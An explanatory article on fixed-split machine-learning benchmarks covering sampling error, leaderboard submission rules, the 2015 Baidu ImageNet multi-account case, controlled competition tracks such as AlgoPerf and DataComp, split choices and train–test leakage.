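# Benchmarking machine-learning models on fixed data splits: how leaderboards and challenge tracks work, and how they fail

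## What is a fixed-split benchmark, and what can its scores show?

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared test for models that learn from examples. Its organisers publish a dataset, divide it once into a part for building models and a part for scoring them, and choose a measure of success. This published division is called the fixed split. Because every team uses the same split, a public leaderboard can rank scores from different laboratories and years together. Researchers commonly justify a new method by its leaderboard rank.

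Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a standard split of the data, an evaluation metric and a public leaderboard. In their example, MNIST, the problem is to identify handwritten digits in small grey images, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images a model identifies correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and the field regards MNIST as solved. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds a social condition, that a community of researchers adopts the dataset and metric as its common framework for comparing methods.

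### Training, validation and test sets

Suppose a team has 70,000 labelled images of digits, the number in MNIST, and wants a program that can read new digits from the same source.

The training set contains 50,000 of the labeled digit images. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its answers, until those answers mostly agree with the labels. High accuracy on these images shows very little about how the model will do on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label and looks the answer up. It scores 100% on the training set but can only guess at a new image, so with ten digits it is right about one time in ten.

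Another 10,000 images form the validation set, which the team uses to make choices that training does not settle, such as the learning rate (how large a correction the procedure applies at each step), the design of the model, and when to stop training. The team might train twenty versions and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. No version learned its parameters from these images, but the winner's score is still a little too high as an estimate of its accuracy on new images, because it won partly by happening to suit these particular 10,000.

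The last 10,000 images are the test set, which the team uses once, on the version it has already chosen. If the team dislikes the result and goes back to change the model, it has used the test set as a validation set and has no unused data left to measure the new model. Adaptive overfitting is the excess score that builds up through such repeated use.

Public benchmarks strain this rule because thousands of teams evaluate their models on the same test set. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt notes that machine-learning practitioners put test sets on the internet, even though statistical principles called for locking them in a vault.

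### From a score to a claim about new data

What anyone wants to know is how often the model would err on all the digits it might ever meet. Nobody can observe that directly. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the penalty when model f answers f(x) and the true label is y: 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one. Then there are two quantities:

- test error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), the average over the n test examples;
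- expected error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population from which the examples came.

A model's score on the test set is a sample mean, and its expected score on the population is a population mean, so inferring the second from the first works as it does in an opinion poll. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify this inference: the test data are independent of the model, meaning they were used neither to train it nor to choose it; the examples are independent draws from a single population; and there are enough examples.

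These conditions are the same however the model works and however it was built, which is a large part of the method's appeal. According to Dive into Deep Learning, theoretical guarantees that a deep neural network will perform well on new data can require an absurd number of training examples, perhaps trillions, while a test set of a few thousand gives a usable estimate for any model.

The conditions also limit a score to the population that was sampled. If all the digits came from American schoolchildren, the score estimates accuracy on American schoolchildren's digits. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that researchers cannot test directly whether a dataset consists of independent draws from one population; the assumption works more as a guide for collecting data. They add that weaker conditions can be enough. For instance, some dependence between model and test set is tolerable, but it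 widens the error bounds, so a larger test set is needed.

### The sampling error of an accuracy

How many examples are enough follows from a short formula. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set holds n independent examples, the measured accuracy varies from one possible test set to another with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 90% accuracy on 10,000 test examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 0.6 points here and 1.9 points with 1,000 examples. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

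The standard error formula treats every example as independent evidence, which is often wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. Accounting for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

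If the top two models on a leaderboard with 10,000 test images score 90.2% and 90.0%, the gap of 0.2 points is twenty images. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points, three times the gap, but testing both models on the same images allows a more precise comparison. If an analyst knows only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), here about 0.42 points, and the 95% interval for the true gap runs from roughly −0.6 to +1.0 points. When the individual answers are available, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, so that only the images on which exactly one model is right affect the gap. If there are 600 such images, the leader is right on 310 and the other model on 290, a split that chance could easily produce between equally accurate models. If there are only 100, the split is 60 to 40, and the lead is right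 at the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for routing decisions in twelve languages, gives a rule of thumb for planning such comparisons. At a 1% significance level, the smallest gap that a test can detect four times out of five is about 3.42 √(d/n), where d is the share of examples on which the two systems disagree. The table applies both formulas.

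| Test examples | 95% interval at 90% accuracy | Smallest detectable gap if models disagree on 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.2 points | 0.3 points |

Detecting a 0.2-point gap at that rate of disagreement would take about 175,000 examples. The main test split of *PolyRoute* has 322. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of those examples on average, so the smallest gap the split can detect between them is 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, which is below that limit.

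The better calculation is often impossible because developers publish only total scores. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, reanalysed a table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. It had to use the weaker method because nobody had released the models' answers to individual questions.

Current leaderboards largely fit this arithmetic. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, where models attempt 500 software-engineering tasks. They drew 5,000 random subsets of the tasks and ranked all 173 models on each. The two models tied for the lead, at 79.2%, could plausibly have ranked anywhere from first to sixth. Thirteen models fell into a leading tier whose order the 500 tasks could not determine, though Xu and colleagues caution that this does not mean the thirteen are equally good.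 The leading tier held more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they studied. In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose thirteen times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks.

A 0.2-point lead on 10,000 examples is usually too small to show which model is better, even if the choice of test examples is the only source of chance. Language models add a second source because they can answer the same question differently on each try. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two effects. When two models were compared on the same questions from MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the noise from the models' varying answers was typically more than twice the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging the scores of several answers per question removes much of the noise from varying answers.

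### Where the practice came from

Splitting data is older than benchmarking. Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed the dataset to other researchers. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, researchers did not begin reusing the same split datasets as public benchmarks until the late 1980s.

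Much of the push for fixed-split benchmarks came from a funder with a credibility problem. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of a speech-recognition pioneer at IBM, begins the story with John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 a committee under Pierce persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a published letter: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." His more lasting complaint was that researchers built elaborate systems, watched them fail in obscure ways, and learned nothing that others could build on. Most American work on general speech recognition stopped for a decade or more.

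When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US defence research agency, the programme needed an answer to Pierce. Wayne adopted a method that Jelinek's group had used at IBM. All the research sites used the same training and test material and the same automatic metric, fixed in advance, and competed on their scores. Liberman calls this the common task method and thinks its first purpose was to convince sceptics. DARPA ran the evaluations from 1987, and the abstract of a talk at the 2011 AAAS meeting describes them as having begun as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

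Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes the rules of the first round. About half of the speech collection was for training and the rest for testing, with separate development and evaluation portions. The National Bureau of Standards picked the test sentences and sent them to the two competing sites, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, only in the last week of February. Each test had 100 sentences, so by the formula above, the score of a system that got 90 right would have an interval of nearly six points either way. The rules barred the sites from tuning their systems by repeated runs on the test material but let them reuse it to compare algorithms and grammars. Pallett conceded that so much reuse "constitutes training on test material". Both sites also already had the full list of sentences from which the test was drawn, and some of their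 grammars used it.

Researchers complained at first that the frequent tests felt like kindergarten. Liberman credits the method with helping newcomers enter the field, since they received a defined task and the data for it, and with giving DARPA evidence of gradual progress that could justify decades of steady funding. Many small improvements added up to usable speech recognition and translation without any single breakthrough.

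### Fair, reproducible and valid

The common task method was meant to produce comparisons that outsiders could trust. That trust depends on fairness, reproducibility and validity. A comparison is fair if the entrants differ only in the thing being compared. A result is reproducible if other people can obtain it again, and valid if the score reflects the ability that people care about. A result can have any one of these properties without the others.

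Scoring alone can make a comparison unfair. Every language-model evaluation runs on a harness, the software that gives the model the questions and extracts its answers. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ran 12 models on the same questions under many harness configurations. One of the same two models came first in 24 of the configurations, and two other models came first in one configuration each, by margins of one and three questions. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues of 107 papers that had examined evaluation practice across machine learning, reports an older example from machine translation. Small choices in preparing the text, such as whether to lowercase it, can change a system's BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) by as much as 1.8, while the top two entries on one popular dataset were 0.14 apart.

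The same review's example for reproducibility comes from reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error. Researchers compared three implementations of one published algorithm, TRPO. On a simulated running task, the best averaged a reward of nearly 2,000 and another about 500, so "the TRPO score" could mean either number.

A reproducible score may still measure the wrong thing. Some classifiers that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to find chest drains, which treat the condition, because most of the positive training images showed patients who already had one. Without those images, performance fell by more than 20% on untreated patients, the cases that matter to doctors.

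Liao and colleagues sort such failures by separating learning problems from tasks. A learning problem is one dataset with one metric, such as accuracy on MNIST. A task is the more loosely defined activity that the learning problem stands for, such as reading handwriting. Internal validity concerns only whether one method really beats another on a given dataset by a given metric. The review finds four recurrent threats to it: differing implementations, faulty or undersized test sets, overfitting through reuse of the test set, and weak baselines (the existing methods a new one is compared with). External validity concerns whether results on the learning problem carry over to the task, or to other datasets that stand for the same task. The chest drains are a failure of external validity, since the classifiers were accurate on the dataset as it stood.

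The further a conclusion goes beyond the dataset, the more evidence it needs besides the score. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, entrants submitted 160 models to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from surveys going back to their birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that concluding such outcomes are unpredictable would require ruling out two other explanations, that the data included too few families and that the surveys omitted important factors.

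Evidence on external validity has to come from more than one dataset, and papers often include few. In a sample of 103 benchmarking papers from 2016 to 2021, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. Where researchers have checked, model rankings usually carry over to new datasets better than scores do. Hardt's essay describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is the same size as ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, but was built to differ from it as much as possible in every other way. The main ImageNet-era designs, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, though accuracies in general do not transfer even between similar datasets. Rankings do not always transfer either, and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not reliably better.

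## How do leaderboards and challenge tracks make comparisons fair?

To keep comparisons fair, organisers protect the test answers with rules on submissions and use tracks to control what entrants may change.

### From upload to final ranking

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) describes a typical contest on Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine-learning competitions. The organiser releases a training set with labels and a test set without them. Each team trains on its own computers and uploads a file with one prediction for every test example. Kaggle divides the test set into a public and a private part and shuffles the two together, so entrants should not know which examples belong to which. The server scores every file on both parts, but the leaderboard shows only the public score while the competition runs. After the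 deadline, Kaggle publishes the private scores, which decide the winner.

Suppose the test set has 20,000 images, half of them public. A team uploads predictions that are right on 9,020 public images and 8,990 private ones. The leaderboard shows the public score, 90.2%, and hides the private score, 89.9%. Over the next two months the team tries forty variants of its model and keeps the changes that raise the public score. The public images now serve as a validation set, but the private images still give an unbiased test because the team has not seen its score on them. The gap between the final public and private scores estimates adaptive overfitting, provided that both parts come from the same population. In one student competition on recognising surfaces from robot sensor data, the two parts came from slightly different populations, which made the scores diverge.

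Every public score reveals a little information about the hidden labels. If the answers are yes or no and the leaderboard shows exact scores, a team can change one answer and resubmit. A rise means the new answer is right, a fall means the old one was, and no change means the example is in the private set. With unlimited submissions, the team could work out all 10,000 public labels without learning anything about images. A limit of five submissions a day allows 450 probes in three months. Rounding the displayed score to a tenth of a percentage point, which is ten images here, hides most single changes. The Ladder, a mechanism that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, updates a team's displayed score only when a submission beats its previous best by a set margin.

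On the forum of DrivenData, another competition platform, an entrant asked for a higher submission limit because the existing one put people who joined late at a disadvantage. The reply in the thread, *Increase submissions limit*, was that organisers set the limit before the start, weighing computing time and the size of the dataset as well as the risk of overfitting to the test set. Teams could get around a limit by opening several accounts, so competitions usually allow each team only one.

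Kaggle entrants must also choose which submissions count before they see the private scores. According to a handbook published by Packt, each competitor picks a few, usually two, for the final ranking. A platform can instead take each team's best private score automatically. When DrivenData announced that it would do this in one contest, an entrant objected in the thread *Will there be a hidden private test set* that "submitting more simply increases the chance to win". The entrant was right, because retraining the same model with a new seed gives a slightly different private score, so each extra upload is another chance at a higher one. DrivenData pointed to its limit of three submissions a day, which reduces the number of chances but still rewards a team for using all of them.

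After the deadline, Kaggle's staff check that the leading entrants followed the rules before the ranking becomes official. OpenAI did more in its 2026 contest Parameter Golf, reproducing every submission on the record-track leaderboard, according to its report *What Parameter Golf taught us*. On the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which covers a family of reasoning puzzles, ARC Prize runs the tests on its semi-private puzzles and verifies those scores, but entrants report their own scores on the public puzzles.

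It is uncertain how much limits on submissions help. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, found little adaptive overfitting, and questioned whether restricting reuse of the test set makes results more reliable. However, the entrants were already subject to Kaggle's rules, so the comparison cannot show what would happen without those rules.

### The Baidu case

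The best-known breach of a submission limit involved ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Its organisers kept the test labels on a server that scored submissions all year round. The rules allowed two submissions a week. On 19 May 2015, the organisers announced that one group had evaded this limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015).

In a second notice, on 2 June, ImageNet (2015) named the Chinese search company Baidu. A Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. One account following the rule could have made about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March.

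The organisers gave two reasons why this mattered. A team that tests many nearly identical models can keep the one that scores best by chance, which gives it "a small but potentially significant advantage". It can also use test results to choose its next research direction, when it should use only the training and validation data. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked it not to submit for 12 months.

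Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). An error means that the correct label is not among a model's five best guesses. Baidu's lead over Google was small, about 220 of ImageNet's 100,000 test images. Nobody established how much of that lead came from the extra submissions, and the organisers said they could not interpret or review any team's results. Baidu was penalised because its result was no longer comparable with those of the other teams, which had tested on the same images far fewer times when choosing their models.

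The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then held an inquiry and, as Chen reported in the South China Morning Post, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the weekly limit. It dismissed the leader, Ren Wu, who rejected the finding and told AIwire (2015) that "we didn't break any rules" and that the accusation of cheating was baseless.

### What tracks hold constant

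Even when everyone follows the submission rules, a ranking doesn't show why one entry beat another. The winner may have had a better algorithm, more data, faster machines or more time to tune hyperparameters. A track rules out some of these explanations by holding the data, model or budget fixed for every entrant, as in a controlled experiment.

Benchmarks differ in what they hold fixed. MLPerf Training (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, 2020) measures how quickly computer systems train a model to a set quality. AlgoPerf, also from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how much a better training algorithm speeds up training on identical machines. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) compares training datasets for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The BabyLM Challenge, which Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues launched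 in 2023, limits language models to no more training text than a child might encounter. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, *MIB*, 2025) compares methods for finding the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour.

| Track | The same for every entrant | What entrants may change |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf, closed division | Dataset, target quality, model, optimiser, data processing | Hardware, software, and listed hyperparameters such as batch size |
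| MLPerf, open division | Dataset, target quality | Hardware, software, model, training procedure |
| AlgoPerf, external tuning | Datasets, models, targets, hardware, number of tuning trials | Training algorithm, batch size, range of hyperparameters to search |
| AlgoPerf, self-tuning | Datasets, models, targets, hardware, one timed run | Training algorithm, batch size, any tuning done within the run |
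| DataComp, filtering | Pool of image–caption pairs, model, training recipe, compute, 38 test sets | Which pairs to train on |
| DataComp, bring your own data | Model, training recipe, compute, 38 test sets | All the training data, as long as it does not overlap with the test sets |
| BabyLM 2023, strict and strict-small | Corpus of 100 million or 10 million words, evaluation tasks | Model and training method |
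| BabyLM 2023, loose | Limit of 100 million words, evaluation tasks | Choice of text, extra non-linguistic data, model and training method |
| MIB, circuit localisation | Language models, tasks, metrics | Method for choosing the important components and connections |
| MIB, causal variable localisation | Language models, tasks, variable to be found, metric | Method for extracting features from internal states and matching them to the variable |

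MLPerf's closed division compares machines by having all entrants train essentially the same model in the same way, so a shorter time reflects better hardware or software. Because a company with a large tuning budget might still find hyperparameters that its rivals missed, the rules let entrants adopt each other's hyperparameters during the review before publication. In the open division, a faster time can have almost any cause. It shows what is achievable, but readers can't attribute it to the machine alone. MLCommons (2026) released version 6.0 of the results in June 2026, with two new benchmarks.

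DataComp entrants compete to build the best training dataset, rather than the best model for a shared dataset. At each of its four scales, every entrant trains the same model on the same number of examples, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion. Repeats count, so an entrant who keeps only a tenth of the candidate pool trains on that tenth ten times. The DataComp team's best dataset produced a model that classified 79.2% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. That was 3.7 percentage points more than OpenAI's model of the same design, trained with the same procedure and compute, so the difference probably comes from the data. However, the result covers only one training recipe, and the dataset may work less well with another.

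BabyLM has changed its rules as entrants found ways around the intended limit. In 2023, everyone in the strict tracks used the same corpus, so a better score meant a better model or training method. From 2024, entrants could assemble their own text within the same word limits, so a win might reflect a better choice of text. The rules also didn't restrict how many times a model could train on its corpus, which let teams with more computing power compensate for scarce data. The 2025 rules capped training at ten passes.

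In MIB's circuit localisation track, entrants try to identify a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task such as arithmetic. In the causal variable localisation track, the organisers specify an intermediate quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition, and entrants try to find where the model represents it. The scores come from interventions on the model. If a method has found the right place, replacing the contents there should change the answer in a predictable way. Both tracks have a public test set for researchers' own reports and a private one for scoring leaderboard submissions, which the organisers run. With models and tasks held constant, Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders, a popular way of breaking internal states into interpretable parts, did no better than raw neurons in the causal variable track.

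### AlgoPerf's rules and results

AlgoPerf shows how much work a controlled comparison takes. Its first competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Neural Network Training*). Each training algorithm had to handle eight workloads, including image classification, translation and speech recognition. Each workload consisted of a dataset, a model, a target score and a time limit. Entrants could choose how the algorithm updated the model's parameters and in what order it used the training examples. The only setting they could adjust separately for each workload was the batch size, the number of examples processed at each step.

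Under the external-tuning rules, an entrant supplied either a range of hyperparameters or a list of five settings, the same for all workloads. The organisers ran five settings on each workload and counted the fastest run that reached the target. They repeated this procedure five times with different seeds and took the median. Under the self-tuning rules, an algorithm got one run with three times the time limit, and any time it spent adjusting its own settings counted. According to the official results page, MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, the organisers did all the runs themselves on identical machines with eight graphics processors, and barred some entrants, such as the working group's chairs, from winning prize money.

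The score combines the eight times. For each workload, let r be the submission's time divided by the fastest time that any entrant achieved. The performance profile ρ(τ) is the share of workloads on which r is at most τ, and the score is the normalised area under it:

score = (1/(τ_max − 1)) ∫ ρ(τ) dτ, integrated from 1 to τ_max.

The competition used τ_max = 4, so each workload adds (4 − r)/3 to a submission's total, where r is the submission's time divided by the fastest time on that workload. The total is then divided by eight. The fastest submission on a workload earns 1 for it, one that takes twice as long earns 0.67, and one that takes four times as long or misses the target earns 0. An algorithm that is fastest on four workloads, takes twice the best time on two and misses the target on the other two scores (4 + 2 × 0.67)/8 = 0.67.

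Distributed Shampoo, an algorithm from a team at Meta, won the external-tuning competition with a score of 0.78, against 0.57 for the organisers' baseline, a well-tuned version of the standard method Adam. It trained about 28% faster than the baseline on average. It was the fastest entrant on only two of the eight workloads, but won because it was reliably good on most of them. In the self-tuning competition, Schedule Free AdamW scored 0.85 and the baseline 0.82. Nobody trained the ResNet image classifier to its target, so the highest possible score was 7/8, or 0.875. The other four self-tuning entries scored 0.33 or less.

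Scores from the two competitions are not comparable, because each score depends on which other entries were competing. When the organisers rescored the self-tuning winner under the external-tuning rules, it got 0.48 and would have come eighth. But on the seven workloads that both completed, it was about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline, even though it used one run and the baseline had five to choose from.

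Another weakness of relative scores is that one entrant can change the order of the others. An algorithm called CASPR Adaptive was so fast at predicting molecular properties that many rivals took more than four times as long and scored zero for that workload. Without that workload, Schedule Free AdamW would have won the external-tuning competition, by 0.81 to 0.77. Removing any other single workload did not change either winner.

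The organisers also had to make two programming frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, equally fast, since entrants could use either. At one stage a speech-recognition workload took twice as long in JAX, only because PyTorch had an optimised routine for one part of the model. The organisers arranged for a similar routine to be written for JAX, and by the end most differences between the frameworks were within 12%. Scoring all the submissions took about 49,000 hours on the eight-processor machines.

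The organisers scored algorithms on the time they took to reach a target on the validation set. The original plan also included separate test-set targets, an important part of the usual procedure, but the organisers dropped them to keep the evaluation simple. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore provide no information about differences between training and test data. To guard against algorithms tailored to the eight known workloads, the organisers added six altered versions that they chose after the submission deadline. An algorithm that failed on an altered version also lost its score for the original. Leaving out the altered versions would have swapped two entrants in the ranking and changed little else, and the organisers recommended dropping them because of their cost.

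*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later self-tuning round with 13 submissions. The organisers had added a language-modelling workload, moved to newer hardware and cut the time limit for self-tuning runs from three times the external-tuning limit to 1.5 times. An updated Schedule Free AdamW came first with a score of 0.568. The runner-up, with 0.519, was entered as AdEMAMix, an algorithm that mixes recent and much older information about the direction of improvement. Its entrants had set the older information to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads were designed for 8,000 to 113,000, so in practice it was ordinary AdamW with good settings. A second AdEMAMix entry, which did use the older information, came twelfth.

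Small changes to the rules would have changed the ranking. If every target were 10% easier, the twelfth-placed AdEMAMix entry would move up to second, the winner would fall to third, and a JAX version of the winning algorithm would rise from fifth to first. The change would help more on some workloads than on others, since the baseline reaches the easier target in about 5% of its original time on one workload and 75% on another. Still, an all-or-nothing target clearly penalises algorithms that narrowly miss it. The two entries for another algorithm, Muon, scored 0.28 and 0.42, mostly because they used different hyperparameters. An AlgoPerf rank therefore measures a particular program with particular settings, and is weaker evidence about the algorithm the program is named after.

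### One split or many?

All these designs also keep the data split fixed. Teams working years apart can therefore compare scores without rerunning each other's models, and pairing the models' answers example by example makes small differences easier to detect. But the data could have been split in many other ways, and a different split might have produced a different winner.

Gorman and Bedrick tested this in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits* (2019) using part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers have traditionally used the same split of a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, with sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for validation and 22 to 24 for testing. Gorman and Bedrick took nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported as the best yet on this split, and compared them again on randomly drawn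 splits. They could not reliably reproduce some of the rankings. They recommended comparing systems on random splits, with statistical tests.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2021) that random splits are too easy. A random split of one collection gives the training and test sets the same topics, period and style, but a working system has to handle text that nobody had collected when it was trained. They also tried deliberately unfavourable splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones, and splits that made the two sets as different as possible. Even these worst-case splits often gave lower error rates than fresh samples from the same domain. They prefer benchmarks with several independently collected test sets. Where that is impossible, they recommend several biased splits over several random ones.

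The two recommendations conflict less than the titles suggest. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know which tagger is better, and redrawing the split shows whether a lead depends on which sentences were in the test set. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know how many errors a system will make on new text. Averaging over more random splits cannot estimate that, because each split draws on the same existing collection.

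Drug research already uses biased splits for this reason. *Therapeutics Data Commons* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform of 66 datasets and 29 leaderboards, including 22 tasks on how the body absorbs, processes and is harmed by chemical compounds. The standard split for these tasks is a scaffold split, which keeps molecules with the same core structure on the same side, so a model cannot score well merely by recognising close relatives of its training molecules. However, it is still a single split, and many of the datasets are small.

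Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, measured how much can be concluded from a single split on these 22 tasks. They replaced the official split by grouping similar molecules into clusters and distributing the clusters over five parts, or folds. Each fold served once as the test set, with the other four used for training and tuning. They repeated this for ten partitions of the molecules and five seeds, so each method received 250 scores per task (10 partitions × 5 seeds × 5 folds). The eleven methods together required more than 1.8 million model fits.

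On the benchmark's own accuracy measures, an ensemble of ten neural networks with Monte Carlo dropout had the best average rank over the whole study. Fredsgaard and colleagues found that a smaller evaluation, with one fold and one seed on each of the 22 tasks, would have produced the same winner in 37.2% of cases. The figure was 20.4% for the quality of predicted probabilities and 39.2% for the quality of predicted ranges.

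These figures make the single split look somewhat worse than it is. Even with 250 scores per task, the study's statistical tests could not distinguish the winner from the four other ensembles, so many of the "wrong" winners were probably about as good as the right one. All ten partitions also reuse the same molecules, so the study measures only how much the results depend on the way the data are divided, which is just part of the uncertainty about new compounds.

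Many researchers train with several seeds on the standard split and report the average. The study found that, with a budget of only five scores, testing once on each of the five folds came closer to the full study's ranking than running five seeds on one fold. Extra seeds average out the randomness of training, but every run is still tested on the same molecules.

Repeated splitting is hard to combine with a conventional leaderboard. An organiser who holds hidden labels can score a file of predictions in seconds, but scoring a method on ten splits requires the entrant's training code and at least ten runs of it, as AlgoPerf's organisers did with their repeated runs. If entrants do the retraining themselves, they need all the labels, and the test set is no longer hidden. Organisers can compromise by keeping one hidden split for the public ranking and expecting anyone who claims a better method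 to show that it still leads on other splits of the public data.

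## How does test information leak across the split?

A test score is a fair estimate of a model's performance only if the test examples are new to the model, and splitting a dataset does not guarantee that. The same photograph may appear in both the training and test sets, or the same patient may have records in both. Leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches the model, or influences its developers' choices, before the final score. It usually makes scores too high.

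For leaked examples, the size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. Let q be the share of test examples that have leaked, a the model's accuracy on them, and c its accuracy on the clean ones. The overall accuracy is qa + (1 − q)c, which is higher than the accuracy on clean examples by

q(a − c).

If a tenth of the test images have leaked and a model gets all of them right but only 70% of the others, its score is 3 percentage points too high. If it gets 99% of the others right, the same leakage adds only 0.1 points.

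### Duplicates in both sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are widely used collections of tiny photographs, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Both come from a much larger collection gathered automatically from the web, where the same photograph can appear several times.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, trained a small neural network on the training images, used it to find the training image nearest to each test image, and inspected the closest pairs by eye. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 891 did. Including duplicates within the test set, 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images were affected. Most of the pairs were near duplicates, such as the same photograph with its colour or position shifted. ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, had an error rate of 26.1% on the whole CIFAR-100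 test set but 2.9% on the test images with a duplicate in the training set.

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the original source and retested six networks. The average error rate rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. Leakage explains only part of the increase. Dropping the 891 leaked images would raise ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 to about 28.3%, but its error on the new test set was 29.2%, so the replacement images were probably harder than average. By the same calculation, most of ResNet-110's increase on CIFAR-10 came from the harder replacements.

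The ranking hardly changed. Two networks that had been 0.01 points apart on CIFAR-10 swapped places, and the order on CIFAR-100 stayed the same. All six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set, so the duplicates helped all of them. Barz and Denzler point out that a smaller network might generalise just as well but score lower because it failed to memorise the duplicates, and so might not have been published. But an audit of 51 datasets found problems, including leakage and conflicting labels, that can change which algorithm appears to work best, according to Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards*.

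Removing identical files often doesn't prevent leakage. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks in which models classify malicious programs from pictures of their bytes. The creators of one, MalNet, had removed files with repeated hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents). But two Android apps can contain the same program and differ only in a signature or version number, so their hashes differ while their pictures are the same. In MalNet-Tiny, a smaller version, 14.9% of the test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. In another benchmark, MaleVis, 50.6% of the test images had an exact or near duplicate in the training set.

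Larson and Leach retrained classifiers on seven of the benchmarks after removing near duplicates, and accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of them. The smaller training sets could also have caused the fall, so the researchers tried adding copies of the remaining training images. Accuracy did not rise, which means that the leaked test images had raised the original scores. On a sixth benchmark, Malimg, about a third of the test images in a random split had near duplicates in training, yet accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. The classifier got about 99% of the clean images right, so leakage could raise the score only slightly.

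Some audits of other image collections have also found small effects. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports duplicates for 5.8% of the test images in AQUA20, a set of underwater photographs. Excluding them lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 91.1%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes image classifiers trained first on a very large general collection, and reports that near duplicates between that collection and the test sets barely affected the results.

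Duplicates can also occur across datasets. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examines datasets of human ratings of image captions, which researchers use to train and test automatic caption scorers. The training set of one dataset, Spica, contains 68.4% of the test examples of another, Polaris. A scorer trained on Spica and tested on Polaris may therefore seem to work on new data when it has already seen most of the answers. The same problem occurs on a larger scale when the training text of language models includes benchmark questions.

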